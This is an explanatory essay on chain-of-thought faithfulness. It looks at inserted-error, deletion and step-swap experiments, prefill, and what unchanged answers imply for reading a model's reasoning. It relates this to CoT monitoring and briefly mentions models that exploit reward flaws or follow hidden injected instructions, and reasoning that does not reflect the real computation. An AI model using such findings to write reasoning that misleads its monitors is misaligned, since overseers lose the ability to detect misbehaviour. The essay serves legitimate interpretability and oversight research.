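# Whether a Model That Ignores an Inserted Reasoning Error Is Unfaithful or Robust

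## The inserted-error test and three readings of an unchanged answer

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step, others because their training rewarded it. It often improves the answer by letting the model solve a problem in parts and combine the results. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model calculating a right triangle's perimeter by finding the missing side, then adding up all three. Such a chain looks like a record of how the model got its answer, and researchers have devised several experiments to test whether it is.

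In one of the simplest tests of whether a model uses its written reasoning, the experimenter inserts a mistake into a step and checks whether the final answer changes. If it does, the model was probably using the text. If the answer stays right, the result is much harder to interpret. The model may have ignored its reasoning, which would make that reasoning a poor guide to what the model does. Or it may have used the reasoning and recovered from the mistake, which most people would count as a strength.

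The experiment is possible because a model generates its reply in small pieces, called tokens, and computes each one from all the text before it, including the reply so far. An experimenter can therefore write the beginning of the reply, and the model continues from there. Programmers call this prefill, and Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for the company's programming interface, describes it this way. No label marks the planted words, though their style or content can give them away. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text inside a model's reasoning, at the start of its answer and in an earlier turn of the conversation. Some recent models recognised the insertion when asked about it, and some drifted back to their original position without mentioning it. Not every model accepts prefill. Anthropic's migration guide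 for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model returns an error if programmers try it, as Claude Fable 5 did. This is one obstacle for outside researchers who want to run the test on frontier models, and most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters.

Developers care about the test's outcome because they read chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, notes that models which exploit a flaw in their training rewards, or fall for instructions hidden in a document, often state this outright in their reasoning. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra ranks monitoring behind alignment as a layer of protection and reports that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor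 than its predecessor's. A monitor can go wrong if the model settled on its answer before writing its reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add the case in which the model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation. An inserted arithmetic error is very different from a hidden plan, but it lets an experimenter test whether the model's answer depends on the written step.

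### One sum, three inner stories

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 20 pencils. How many are left? The model writes 12 x 8 = 96, then 96 - 20 = 76, and answers 76. The experimenter changes the first line to 12 x 8 = 98, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model works from the edited line, it subtracts 20 from 98 and answers 78, which is called error propagation.

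Suppose the model answers 76 instead. If it first writes that 12 x 8 is really 96, readers can see that it corrected the error. The right answer is puzzling only when the text contains no such correction.

Perhaps the two lines of arithmetic were decorative steps, which look useful but have little or no causal influence on the answer. The model may have worked out 76 while processing the question, or gone back to the question when answering and worked it out then. If so, the size of the planted error should make no difference, and the model would also have answered 76 after a first line of 12 x 8 = 5.

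In silent correction, by contrast, the model does build its answer from the written steps. When it reaches the subtraction, it draws on the first line, internally detects that 12 x 8 is not 98, and uses 96 without writing down the correction. Barez and colleagues give an example in which the model made the error itself. It calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when the correct value is 13, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the error.

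The model may also have had redundant routes to the answer, meaning two or more processes that could each produce it without the others. One route would use the written product, and another would work directly from the numbers in the question. On the unedited chain, both give the same answer. After the edit, the first leads to 78 and the second to 76, and the model answers 76. No part of the model needs to detect the error. The written line could still have a function, because it could have produced the answer by itself if the direct route had failed, for instance with numbers too large for the model to multiply without writing anything down.

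These readings are hard to separate. A model can only replace 98 with 96 if it can get 96 from somewhere other than the edited line, so every silent correction involves a second source for the number. It counts as a correction because the model detects the conflict and then continues along the written chain with the repaired value. Redundancy is similarly hard to tell from decoration, because a model that could use a route through the text but never does is very hard to distinguish from one that has no such route.

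The three readings have different implications for someone checking the chain for signs of trouble. If the steps are decorative, a monitor that relies on them is relying on text that did not steer the model. If the model silently corrected the error, the chain is a decent guide to its reasoning but omits the correction. If the model had redundant routes to the answer, the chain shows a real cause of that answer, but removing the cause might not change what the model does.

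### The experiment of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, introduced the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, trained with human feedback, on eight multiple-choice tasks. AQuA consists of algebra word problems, and LogiQA of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. MMLU draws on exams in 57 subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the best continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged only four sentences.

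To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model, which had not been trained on human feedback, write a wrong version of one sentence in the chain of reasoning. They kept the chain up to that point, added the wrong sentence, and let the assistant model write the rest. Then they asked the assistant model for the single most likely answer.

In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population owns a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question asks what share of the population owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model concluded that the share was 6%. No option offered 6%, so it chose 4.67%. They present this as the model taking the nearest option, but 7.2 is slightly nearer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had picked the nearest option, its answer would have counted as unchanged even though it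 had followed the error to 6%. Multiple choice can therefore hide error propagation, which is a reason to prefer questions like the pencil sum, where the model must produce the number itself.

The researchers summarised each task in a score called the area over the curve. For chains of a given length, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the chain stood before the mistake. The area above that curve is 0 if no mistake ever changes the answer and 1 if every mistake does. They then averaged across chain lengths, giving common lengths more weight. In idealised form:

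AOC = Σₙ wₙ (1 − ∫₀¹ mₙ(x) dx)

Here wₙ is the share of chains with n sentences, and mₙ(x) is the share of those chains that keep their original answer when a fraction x of the chain precedes the mistake. A score of 0.52 means, roughly, that a mistake changed the answer half the time, averaged over its possible positions in the chain.

AQuA scored 0.52 and ARC Easy 0.07, with the other tasks in between. The table also gives the model's accuracy with and without a chain, and the results of a companion test in which the researchers cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately.

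| Task | Score, added mistakes | Score, chain cut short | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.52 | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.31 | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.20 | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.15 | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.11 | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 0.07 | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

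Lanham and colleagues took a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces after its conclusion is already fixed. Barez and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence of silent error correction. Both readings are consistent with an answer that stays the same after an error is inserted, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. By the researchers' own informal check, the mistake-writing model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have contained nothing that should have changed the answer. Random sampling can have the opposite effect, because the model wrote the rest of each chain afresh and could reach a different answer even if the mistake had no influence. This probably matters most on AQuA, where the original answer was wrong more often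 than not, so most comparisons there don't test the disputed case, in which a correct answer survives the mistake.

Two further tests in the same paper count against the idea that chains of thought never affect the answer. To test whether chains help merely by giving the model more computing time before it answers, the researchers replaced them with rows of dots, and accuracy did not improve. They also had a model paraphrase the chains, in case the original wording hid useful information, and accuracy stayed about the same. Where a chain helps, its content therefore seems to be the reason, at least in this model.

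On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain first changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The researchers inferred that more capable models tend to produce less faithful reasoning, because a model that can already predict the answer confidently has less need for the chain. This comparison involved no inserted errors. It shows that the larger model could more often reach the same answer without a chain, but not how it used the chain when it had one.

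Lanham and colleagues cautioned that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, and that reasoning written before it may not be. Someone who adds up a bill in their head and then writes out the addition has given an accurate account, although the writing had no effect on the total. Similarly, a model that settled on 76 while reading the question, by multiplying and then subtracting, could accurately describe those steps afterward. The researchers also said a key limitation was that they could not independently observe the model's internal process to check the written reasoning against it.

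### What "faithful" can mean

Much of the disagreement over unchanged answers comes from using the word "faithful" for three different properties. Researchers may call a chain faithful if the answer depends on it, so that changing a step changes the answer. They may also call it faithful if it reports the process that went on inside the model, or if its steps, as written, validly support the answer.

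The inserted-error test measures causal dependence, but only for the step that the experimenter edited. Papers use different terms for this. Barez and colleagues call it causal relevance, and consider a step irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. They reserve "causal dependence" for the broader requirement that the conclusion rest on the stated reasons and not on some unstated factor, such as a hint in the prompt.

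Accurate reporting is closest to the ordinary meaning of "faithful", and Lanham and colleagues adopted it as their definition. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make it more exact in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They call a step faithful if the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) encode the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output. They distinguish this from whether a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for, and argue that evidence for either does not establish the other.

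Validity depends only on the text, so a reader can check it without access to the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come with invalid reasoning, and more often when the problems are harder.

The pencil sum shows that dependence, accuracy and validity need not occur together. If the model follows the planted error and answers 78, the answer depends on the text, and the text may well report how the model got there, but the text is invalid because 12 x 8 is not 98. If the model did the sum internally and then wrote the correct lines, the text is valid and possibly accurate, but the answer does not depend on it. A chain that reads "12 x 8 = 98, so 76 are left" is invalid however the model reached 76.

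Some studies use one label for several of these properties. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect unfaithful reasoning, counts a chain as unfaithful if the model wrote it to justify a predetermined answer or if its logic has gaps or contradictions. Barez and colleagues list validity, which they call soundness, among the properties jointly necessary for a faithful explanation, though they have just conceded that it is not strictly required because a model can itself reason badly. By their criteria, silent correction violates relevance, soundness and completeness (disclosing everything that causally mattered), but not necessarily dependence, since even the faulty step may help the model reach its conclusion. They still rate such a chain as partially useful.

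*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, uses "faithful" in yet another sense, to describe a step that sticks to the document. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The benchmark's case study describes two ways this happened. In one, the model fell back on memorised knowledge that happened to be right. In the other, it partly recognised its error and adjusted in a later step. The models made these errors themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a model still answers correctly after an error is inserted. The results do suggest that shortcuts and corrections both occur, and that a count of correct answers won't distinguish between them.

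*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separately measures which steps an answer depends on and which steps support it in meaning, then compares the two. The model tended to be more uncertain about answers that were more unfaithful by this measure, but unfaithfulness had no consistent link with correctness, so a correct answer seems to be weak evidence of faithfulness.

So an unchanged answer does not by itself make a chain unfaithful in the sense of misreporting the model's process. The experimenter also changed the model's 96 to 98. If the model ignores the 98, the edit has made the chain misdescribe the model's computation, and the original chain may have been accurate.

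### The control run and the two forms of the test

The question-only control tests what the model can do without a chain. The model sees the pencil question and must answer immediately. If it answers 76, it can reach the answer without written steps. This makes decoration and redundancy possible but doesn't show that either occurred, because a model may use a chain it doesn't need. If it fails, both readings become harder to defend for that question, at least the versions in which the model gets the answer directly from the question.

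The control has to compare answers question by question, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when the model gets different questions right with and without a chain. On LogiQA, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 42% without a chain and 43% with one, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score for added mistakes.

The inserted-error test comes in two forms. In the continuation test, the experimenter cuts the chain after the planted error and the model writes the rest, as in the main experiment of 2023. The model can then object, recalculate or carry on from 98. This form tests whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates that question from whether the model needs its chain at all, which researchers study by shortening the chain or removing steps.

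In the completed-chain test, the model receives a whole edited chain and supplies only the answer, so it has to make any correction while computing that answer, without writing it out. The experimenter must also decide whether to carry the error through the later lines. If the second line still reads 96 - 20 = 76, the model can copy the 76 without using the line that contains the error. If the second line is changed to 98 - 20 = 78, the model has to go against two lines of text to get the sum right. Lanham and colleagues faced a similar problem in their paraphrasing test. They chose not to reword whole chains because the last steps nearly always contain the final answer, which the model would have repeated. In their closest counterpart to a completed-chain test, they cut the chain short and asked for an answer at once, though that text contained no planted mistake. The choice between the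 two forms of the test can change how often an answer survives, so a survival rate means little unless the study states which form it used.

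## The case that the written reasoning did not matter

Developers, auditors and ordinary users who rely on a chain of thought assume that the written steps cause the model's answer. As Saffarini explains in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, this means the steps are not a presentable account added to an answer that the model reached some other way. An inserted error tests this assumption. If a model is solving 12 x 8 - 20 and its first line is changed to 12 x 8 = 98, an answer of 76 can't have come from subtracting 20 from the written number. The simplest explanation is that the model wasn't using the written steps.

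Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If the model got its original answer from the written steps, it also gets its answer from them after the edit.
2. A model that gets its answer from the written steps takes each step as it stands.
3. Taken as it stands, the edited step leads to a different answer.
4. The model's answer stayed the same.

Therefore the model did not get its original answer from the written steps, and the answer came from somewhere else.

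The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The experimenter observes the unchanged answer directly and can make premise 3 true by choosing the edit well. The dispute is over premises 1 and 2. If the model silently corrects the error, premise 2 is false, because the model is still working through the written steps but using 96 where the text has 98. Premise 1 may be false if the model has more than one way to reach the answer, since it may have relied on the written product in the original run and switched to a direct calculation once the two results disagreed.

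A supporter of the argument can reply that the model had a second source for the right number, whether it repaired the 98 or bypassed it. It could presumably have used that source when the text was right too, so the written line gave it nothing it lacked. This is a good argument that the line was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the line, since someone who can do a sum in their head may still use a calculator.

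Several groups have put forward versions of the conclusion that the written reasoning did not matter. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigate the Decoupling Hypothesis, that correct answers often hide fragile, after-the-fact rationalisations with no causal connection to the model's prediction. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to make models rely on their chains of thought by penalising unfaithful reasoning, but the answers were still often causally independent of what the chains contained. Zhao, Sun and colleagues class most reasoning steps as decorative, but find that others strongly influence the answer.

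If the answer did not come from the edited step, it would help to know when the model reached it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that several families of reasoning models gave to possible answers at the end of each step. The models typically moved from shifting guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Steps after this "commitment boundary" did not change the answer's probability. Stopping the models there shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

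An error inserted after the boundary would probably have little effect, because the model has already settled on its answer. But the steps before the boundary may have led the model to that answer, so the finding is evidence only that the later steps did not matter. An experimenter who inserts an error near the end and sees no change learns little about whether the earlier steps mattered.

### Asking the model for two answers

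An answer may also stay the same because the edit garbled the reasoning, so that the model couldn't follow it and started again from the question. *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 workshop paper by Saffarini, uses a test meant to rule this out. After the edit, the model has to give two answers, one that follows the corrupted reasoning to its conclusion and one that it works out from scratch. For the pencil sum, these would be 78 and 76. A model that can give 78 when asked has read the faulty line and can carry the error through the subtraction. If its ordinary answer is still 76, the reason isn't that it was unable to follow the text. Saffarini therefore calls a chain decorative only if the answer stays the same after the error is inserted and the model can also repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked.

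Requiring two answers also helps with premise 3. When the model follows the edit to a different number, the experimenter knows the edit had consequences. Lanham and colleagues checked the quality of their planted mistakes only informally.

This test is only weak evidence against either rival reading. A model that silently changes 98 back to 96 could still give 78 when asked to follow the text, because it can correct an error and also work out what would follow from it. The from-scratch answer shows that the model can solve the problem without relying on the faulty line, as a redundant route requires. The request may also change the model's behaviour, since asking for two answers suggests that they differ.

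Saffarini ran the test on eleven models, in one of the few inserted-error studies of large commercial systems. Four models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4 and Opus 4.7) and seven from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with smaller versions of each). Each model was tested on 30 problems with four kinds of corruption: a changed calculation, a reversed logical step, a swapped fact and a deleted step. That made 120 trials per model and 1,320 in total.

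Across all models, 56.1% of trials were faithful, meaning that the answer depended on the written steps. The newest frontier models in the study reached 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59%, and the smallest 35% to 42%. With 120 trials per model, each rate has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, and more if different corruptions of the same problem tend to have the same outcome. The differences between the groups are probably real, but the rankings within each group are unreliable.

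Only part of the other 43.9% is decorative. Saffarini puts decorative chains at roughly a fifth of all trials, which leaves about a quarter in neither class. In those trials, the model presumably didn't repeat the corrupted reasoning, so its unchanged answer didn't meet the definition of decorative.

Lanham and colleagues inferred that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning, but here the newer models look more faithful. The newer models may just be better at following a faulty argument to its conclusion when asked. If a small model makes mistakes while trying to follow the corrupted text, its faithfulness score could fall even though its ordinary answers depend on its written reasoning as much as a larger model's do.

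### Asking the model whether it sees an error

Saffarini also gave the models corrupted chains and asked whether the chains contained an error. The models detected the error in 4.1% of 1,320 trials with a hint and 1.5% of 330 trials without one. The detection rate was close to zero for every model, including the newest.

These figures seem to count against silent correction. To replace 98 with 96, a model has to detect that 98 is wrong. If it misses the error when asked to look, it seems unlikely to catch the same error unprompted while working on something else. And if models detect fewer than one error in twenty, correction can hardly explain unchanged answers in a fifth of trials.

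However, the test measures only what models report, so it can't detect silent correction. When a model reaches the subtraction, it might recompute 12 x 8 and use the result without ever representing the written 98 as a mistake that it could later describe. Checking a chain also requires judging several paragraphs of text, whereas a model completing the chain needs only one number when it subtracts.

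The detection rates are also suspiciously low. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would find about half of the errors. To find only 1.5%, either the models must have approved almost everything or the scoring must have required more than a bare "yes". Either could keep the detection rate low even if the models had registered the errors internally. To interpret the figure, readers would also want to know how often the same models reported errors in clean chains.

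Apparent detection rose above 95% when the chains followed a template labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3". Saffarini discounts this result because the template let models find the error by matching pieces of text, and recommends using a model's real, multi-paragraph chain. That's sensible, but apparent detection still changes from almost always to almost never when the layout changes. The hinted trials also covered all four kinds of corruption. In a quarter of them the experimenter had deleted a step, so the remaining text may have contained no false statement to find.

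Near-zero detection is therefore decent evidence against silent correction in which the model represents the error in a form it can report when asked. It is much weaker evidence against silent correction in which the network computes with the right value but keeps no reportable record of the conflict. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine the models' activations, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't make available to outsiders for the models in this study.

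### Deleting a step

Instead of corrupting a sentence, an experimenter can remove it, show the model the question with the rest of the chain, and ask for the answer. Repeating this for every sentence gives the share of sentences that were individually necessary:

Necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[y₋ᵢ ≠ y]

Here n is the number of sentences, y is the original answer, and y₋ᵢ is the model's answer without sentence i. The bracket is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A score near zero means that removing almost any single sentence leaves the answer unchanged, so the chain looks decorative, much as it does when errors in it don't affect the answer.

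But deleting a step, unlike inserting an error, doesn't give the model a false value to follow. If the line 12 x 8 = 96 is removed, nothing in the text points towards 78. The experimenter loses the most convincing sign that a model is using its text, which is that it follows a particular error to the wrong answer that error implies. A wrong answer after a deletion might only mean that the incomplete chain confused the model.

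Deleting a line of reasoning, instead of inserting an error, rules out the explanation that the model silently corrected a false statement. An unchanged answer then has to come from the remaining text, the question or the model's memory. The model might still rebuild the missing line internally, which is close to correction, but it has no conflict to detect. If answers to the same questions stayed the same equally often after deletions and inserted errors, supporters of the view that the written reasoning is decorative could fairly say that error detection wasn't needed to explain the result.

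Deletion also tends to understate how much a model uses its chain, because sentences repeat each other. In the pencil example, removing the first line leaves 96 - 20 = 76, which contains everything the model needs. Removing the second line leaves 96 and an easy subtraction. Both lines get a necessity score of zero, yet a model that couldn't multiply without writing would fail if it lost both.

A quarter of the trials behind Saffarini's pooled figure of 56.1% were deletions, which is a reason for caution. In those trials, following the corrupted reasoning may still lead to the original answer. The model's two answers would then agree, and we couldn't tell from the trial which source the model used.

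### Replacing a step with text from another problem

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more selective experiment in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They first identified the steps least likely to affect the answer, then destroyed the content of those steps. They tested open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, logic and planning.

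Li and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate when a model had settled on its answer. A model normally converts its internal activations into next-token probabilities only at its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers, which gives a rough view of the answer as it forms. At the end of each reasoning step, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer and treated anything above 0.3 as commitment. They then checked whether the written text had stated that answer yet. On average, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps.

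Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches between the internal signal and the text into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0% of about 168,000 recorded mismatches, was the "confabulated step", in which the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. Typically, the model already assigns the right answer a high probability but keeps reasoning as though it were undecided. Despite the name, they use the label only to describe this pattern over time, and they allow that such steps may contribute in ways their measure doesn't capture.

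Some of their supporting evidence is close to circular. They selected the CS steps because the probability barely moved, so one would expect the committed answer to stay the same during those steps. They found that it never changed during a CS step in 314 chains containing them, and they take this as a sign that the model wasn't doing any real checking.

The swap experiment is more informative because it changes the text. It used 1,733 chains in which CS was the only type of mismatch above a set severity. Li and colleagues replaced one CS step with an equally long passage from a CS step in another problem's chain, left the rest unchanged, and had the model give a short answer. For comparison, they did the same to a nearby step and to a random step that was not CS.

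| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| CS step, all benchmarks | -0.002 |
| Nearby step, all benchmarks | -0.020 |
| Random non-CS step, all benchmarks | -0.021 |
| CS step, PrOntoQA only | -0.088 |
| CS step, object-tracking task only | +0.097 |

The changes are proportions, so -0.002 means a loss of 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing another step caused a loss of about two points. On average, the models did not need the content of CS steps and relied only slightly more on the content of other steps, which is roughly what the decorative reading predicts.

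Replacing any step at all hurts performance only slightly. This may be because most steps are unused, or because the model recovered what it needed from the remaining chain, which may have included the answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that, in chains ending with an explicit answer line, corruption experiments detect where the answer appears in the text rather than where the model computes it.

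Li and colleagues conclude that the models actively ignored the CS steps. The results for individual benchmarks make this hard to accept as a general claim. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems in which each step depends closely on others, replacing a CS step lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. On a task that requires tracking objects as people exchange them, it raised accuracy by 9.7 points. If a model ignores a line, replacing that line with nonsense should not improve its accuracy. The average change is therefore near zero despite real effects in opposite directions. Even within one benchmark, a change in accuracy can understate the number of changed answers, because answers that go from right to wrong cancel those that go from wrong to right.

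The PrOntoQA result also bears on the argument from early commitment. The models' favoured answers had stopped changing by the logit-lens measure, yet some of their final answers still depended on the content of the text. A model can therefore favour an answer early and still need the later steps to keep favouring it.

This experiment also differs from one that inserts an ordinary error. The model can skip a line from an unrelated problem, such as a remark about someone's running speed in a problem about pencils, because the line does not provide an alternative to any value the model needs. An error such as 12 x 8 = 98 does provide one, so models that tolerate irrelevant text may still follow a plausible mistake.

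Li and colleagues also cut chains short at a CS step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same chains at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut them at a nearby step. But they had chosen the CS step where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, so some advantage over a random cut was likely. The advantage over a nearby cut disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the benchmarks of competition mathematics and difficult science questions. They suggest this is because the model may still be computing when it writes these steps on harder problems.

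### Dependence on the text and the process behind it

If an answer stays the same after an edit that should have changed it, the answer did not depend on that step as written, given everything else the model could see. It doesn't follow that the chain as a whole did not matter, and for the models that Li and colleagues studied, that conclusion would be false. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy averaged 27.0% without a chain and 68.6% with one. Writing out the reasoning must have helped these models reach correct answers, even if many of the individual steps were unnecessary.

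Low dependence on the written reasoning also doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. In one of the chains from Li and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had to say which of five students had the highest average running speed. From the first step, it gave the correct answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. It then correctly calculated all five speeds over ten more steps, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. The model may have compared the speeds internally before it wrote them down, in which case the text is a late but accurate account. Or it may have picked Evelyn by some shortcut and then produced a calculation to match.

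In another chain, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout fifteen steps of a physics problem. Its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second, while the correct value was 1.58. Something other than this calculation made the model favour B, possibly just a preference for that letter. An error inserted late in either chain might well leave the model's preferred answer unchanged, and the experimenter would then record the same result for both.

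## The case that the model silently corrected the error

An answer can stay right because the model detected the faulty step and rejected it. In the pencil sum, a model that silently replaces 98 with 96 still follows the written plan of multiplying and then subtracting, and only the false number has no effect on the result. An experimenter who concludes from the unchanged answer that the model ignored its reasoning mistakes this correction for unfaithfulness.

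*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-4 seems to silently correct an error. In the question, Josie has 10 acres of vines, each acre yields 5 tons of grapes, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 where the chain of thought restated the yield. GPT-4 continued with 10 x 5 = 50 tons, doubled that to get 100 barrels, and never mentioned the 7. It presumably took the 5 from the question, then worked through the remaining steps in order.

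If models check their text in this way, they should recover from blatant errors more often than from subtle ones. They should also recover more often when the text looks unreliable and when the right value is easy to find. A model that never uses the step should show none of these patterns. Yee and colleagues tested all three predictions in the first study to separate recoveries that show up in the text from those that don't.

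### Sorting the recoveries

The study used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are large models from before companies trained models to reason at length. The arithmetic word problems came from MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 300 of the model's own chains that led to the right answer, and they discarded chains with invalid reasoning. They then ran a continuation test, in which they changed a number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would have led to a wrong answer if the model had followed it.

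Three undergraduate annotators then read every continuation that ended in the right answer and sorted it into one of five types. After "12 x 8 = 98", the types would look roughly like this:

- The model says that 98 is wrong and repairs it.
- It does the multiplication again and gets 96, without comment.
- It simply writes 96 straight after the error.
- It writes something unintelligible, then gets the right answer.
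- It writes something like "98 - 20 = 76", with no trace of how it recovered.

Yee and colleagues call the first three faithful and the last two unfaithful. By "faithful" they mean that the text gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, so their labels describe the text directly and the process behind it only indirectly. "Visible recoveries" and "unexplained recoveries" are clearer names for the two groups.

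In the body of the paper, the researchers describe a faithful recovery as one in which the model explicitly identifies the error, but under their annotation rules a model that restates the right value without remark also qualifies. Some silent corrections are therefore counted as faithful, so a high rate of faithful recovery doesn't mean that the model often admitted the mistake. The unexplained recoveries may also include silent corrections, along with cases in which the model never used the incorrect step.

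### Errors of 1 and errors of 101

In the first experiment, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the same number in the same chain. The table gives the share of all trials, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Error | Right answer (%) | Visible recovery (%) | Unexplained, no trace (%) | Unexplained, unintelligible text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 76 | 55 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97 | 87 | 5 | 5 |
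| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 64 | 3 | 55 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89 | 2 | 76 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 49 | 4 | 42 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 89 | 16 | 48 | 25 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, on every dataset. The biggest change was Llama's on GSM8K, from 32% to 79%.

Claude 3 Opus is the most useful case because it almost never repaired an error visibly. Its unexplained recoveries rose from 61% of trials to 87%. Because the researchers compared the same problems at both error sizes, the outcome must have depended on the size in at least a quarter of the trials. The written number affected what the model did in those trials, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the steps had no effect on its answer. Someone looking only at the +101 condition would miss this, because they would see a right answer and no sign that the model had read the line.

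This doesn't rule out the possibility that the written reasoning was decorative in the remaining trials. Claude recovered without explanation from 61% of the +1 errors, and a model that ignored the step would give the same answers at both error sizes. It also doesn't rule out redundant routes. Suppose one process works from the written reasoning and another works from the question, and the model chooses the more plausible result. A total of 177 pencils left over is less plausible than 77, so the model would choose the answer worked out from the question more often when the error was larger. Its recovery rate would then depend on the size of the error even if it never identified the faulty line.

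Llama's overall results look similar, but the details are less so. Its unexplained recoveries rose from 44% to 73%, mostly because more continuations contained unintelligible text. Recoveries that left no trace rose by only six points, and on SVAMP they fell from 57% to 50%. An error of 101 evidently disrupted Llama's writing, which is evidence that the number affected the model, but garbled text does not much resemble silent correction.

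GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with unexplained recoveries falling from 21% to 10% and visible ones rising from 55% to 87%. Because each problem was tested with both sizes of error, the results can also be compared problem by problem. On ASDiv, GPT-4 recovered without explanation from 65 of the 228 errors of 1. With errors of 101, it recovered without explanation on only 26 of the 228 problems and got only 6 wrong. So in at least 33 of those 65 problems, it must have recovered visibly from the larger error. In about half of the cases that had looked like indifference to the text, the model visibly corrected the same number in the same place once the error was large enough.

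That favours silent correction, because a model must have processed a step to repair it visibly. It isn't conclusive, since GPT-4 could have skipped over the 16 that replaced 15 and still have reacted to 116. But it shows that an unexplained recovery from a small error is poor evidence that the step had no role in the computation.

### Stray characters and a warning

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make the models expect mistakes. In one condition, they replaced ten characters at random in the text before the error but left the numbers alone. In the other, they added to the usual instruction to think step by step, telling the model to be careful to notice and fix mistakes.

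| Model | Condition | Right answer (%) | Visible recovery (%) | Unexplained recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Baseline | 77 | 57 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | Stray characters | 87 | 71 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | Warning | 82 | 64 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Baseline | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stray characters | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Warning | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | Baseline | 60 | 4 | 56 |
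| Llama 3 70B | Stray characters | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | Warning | 58 | 8 | 50 |

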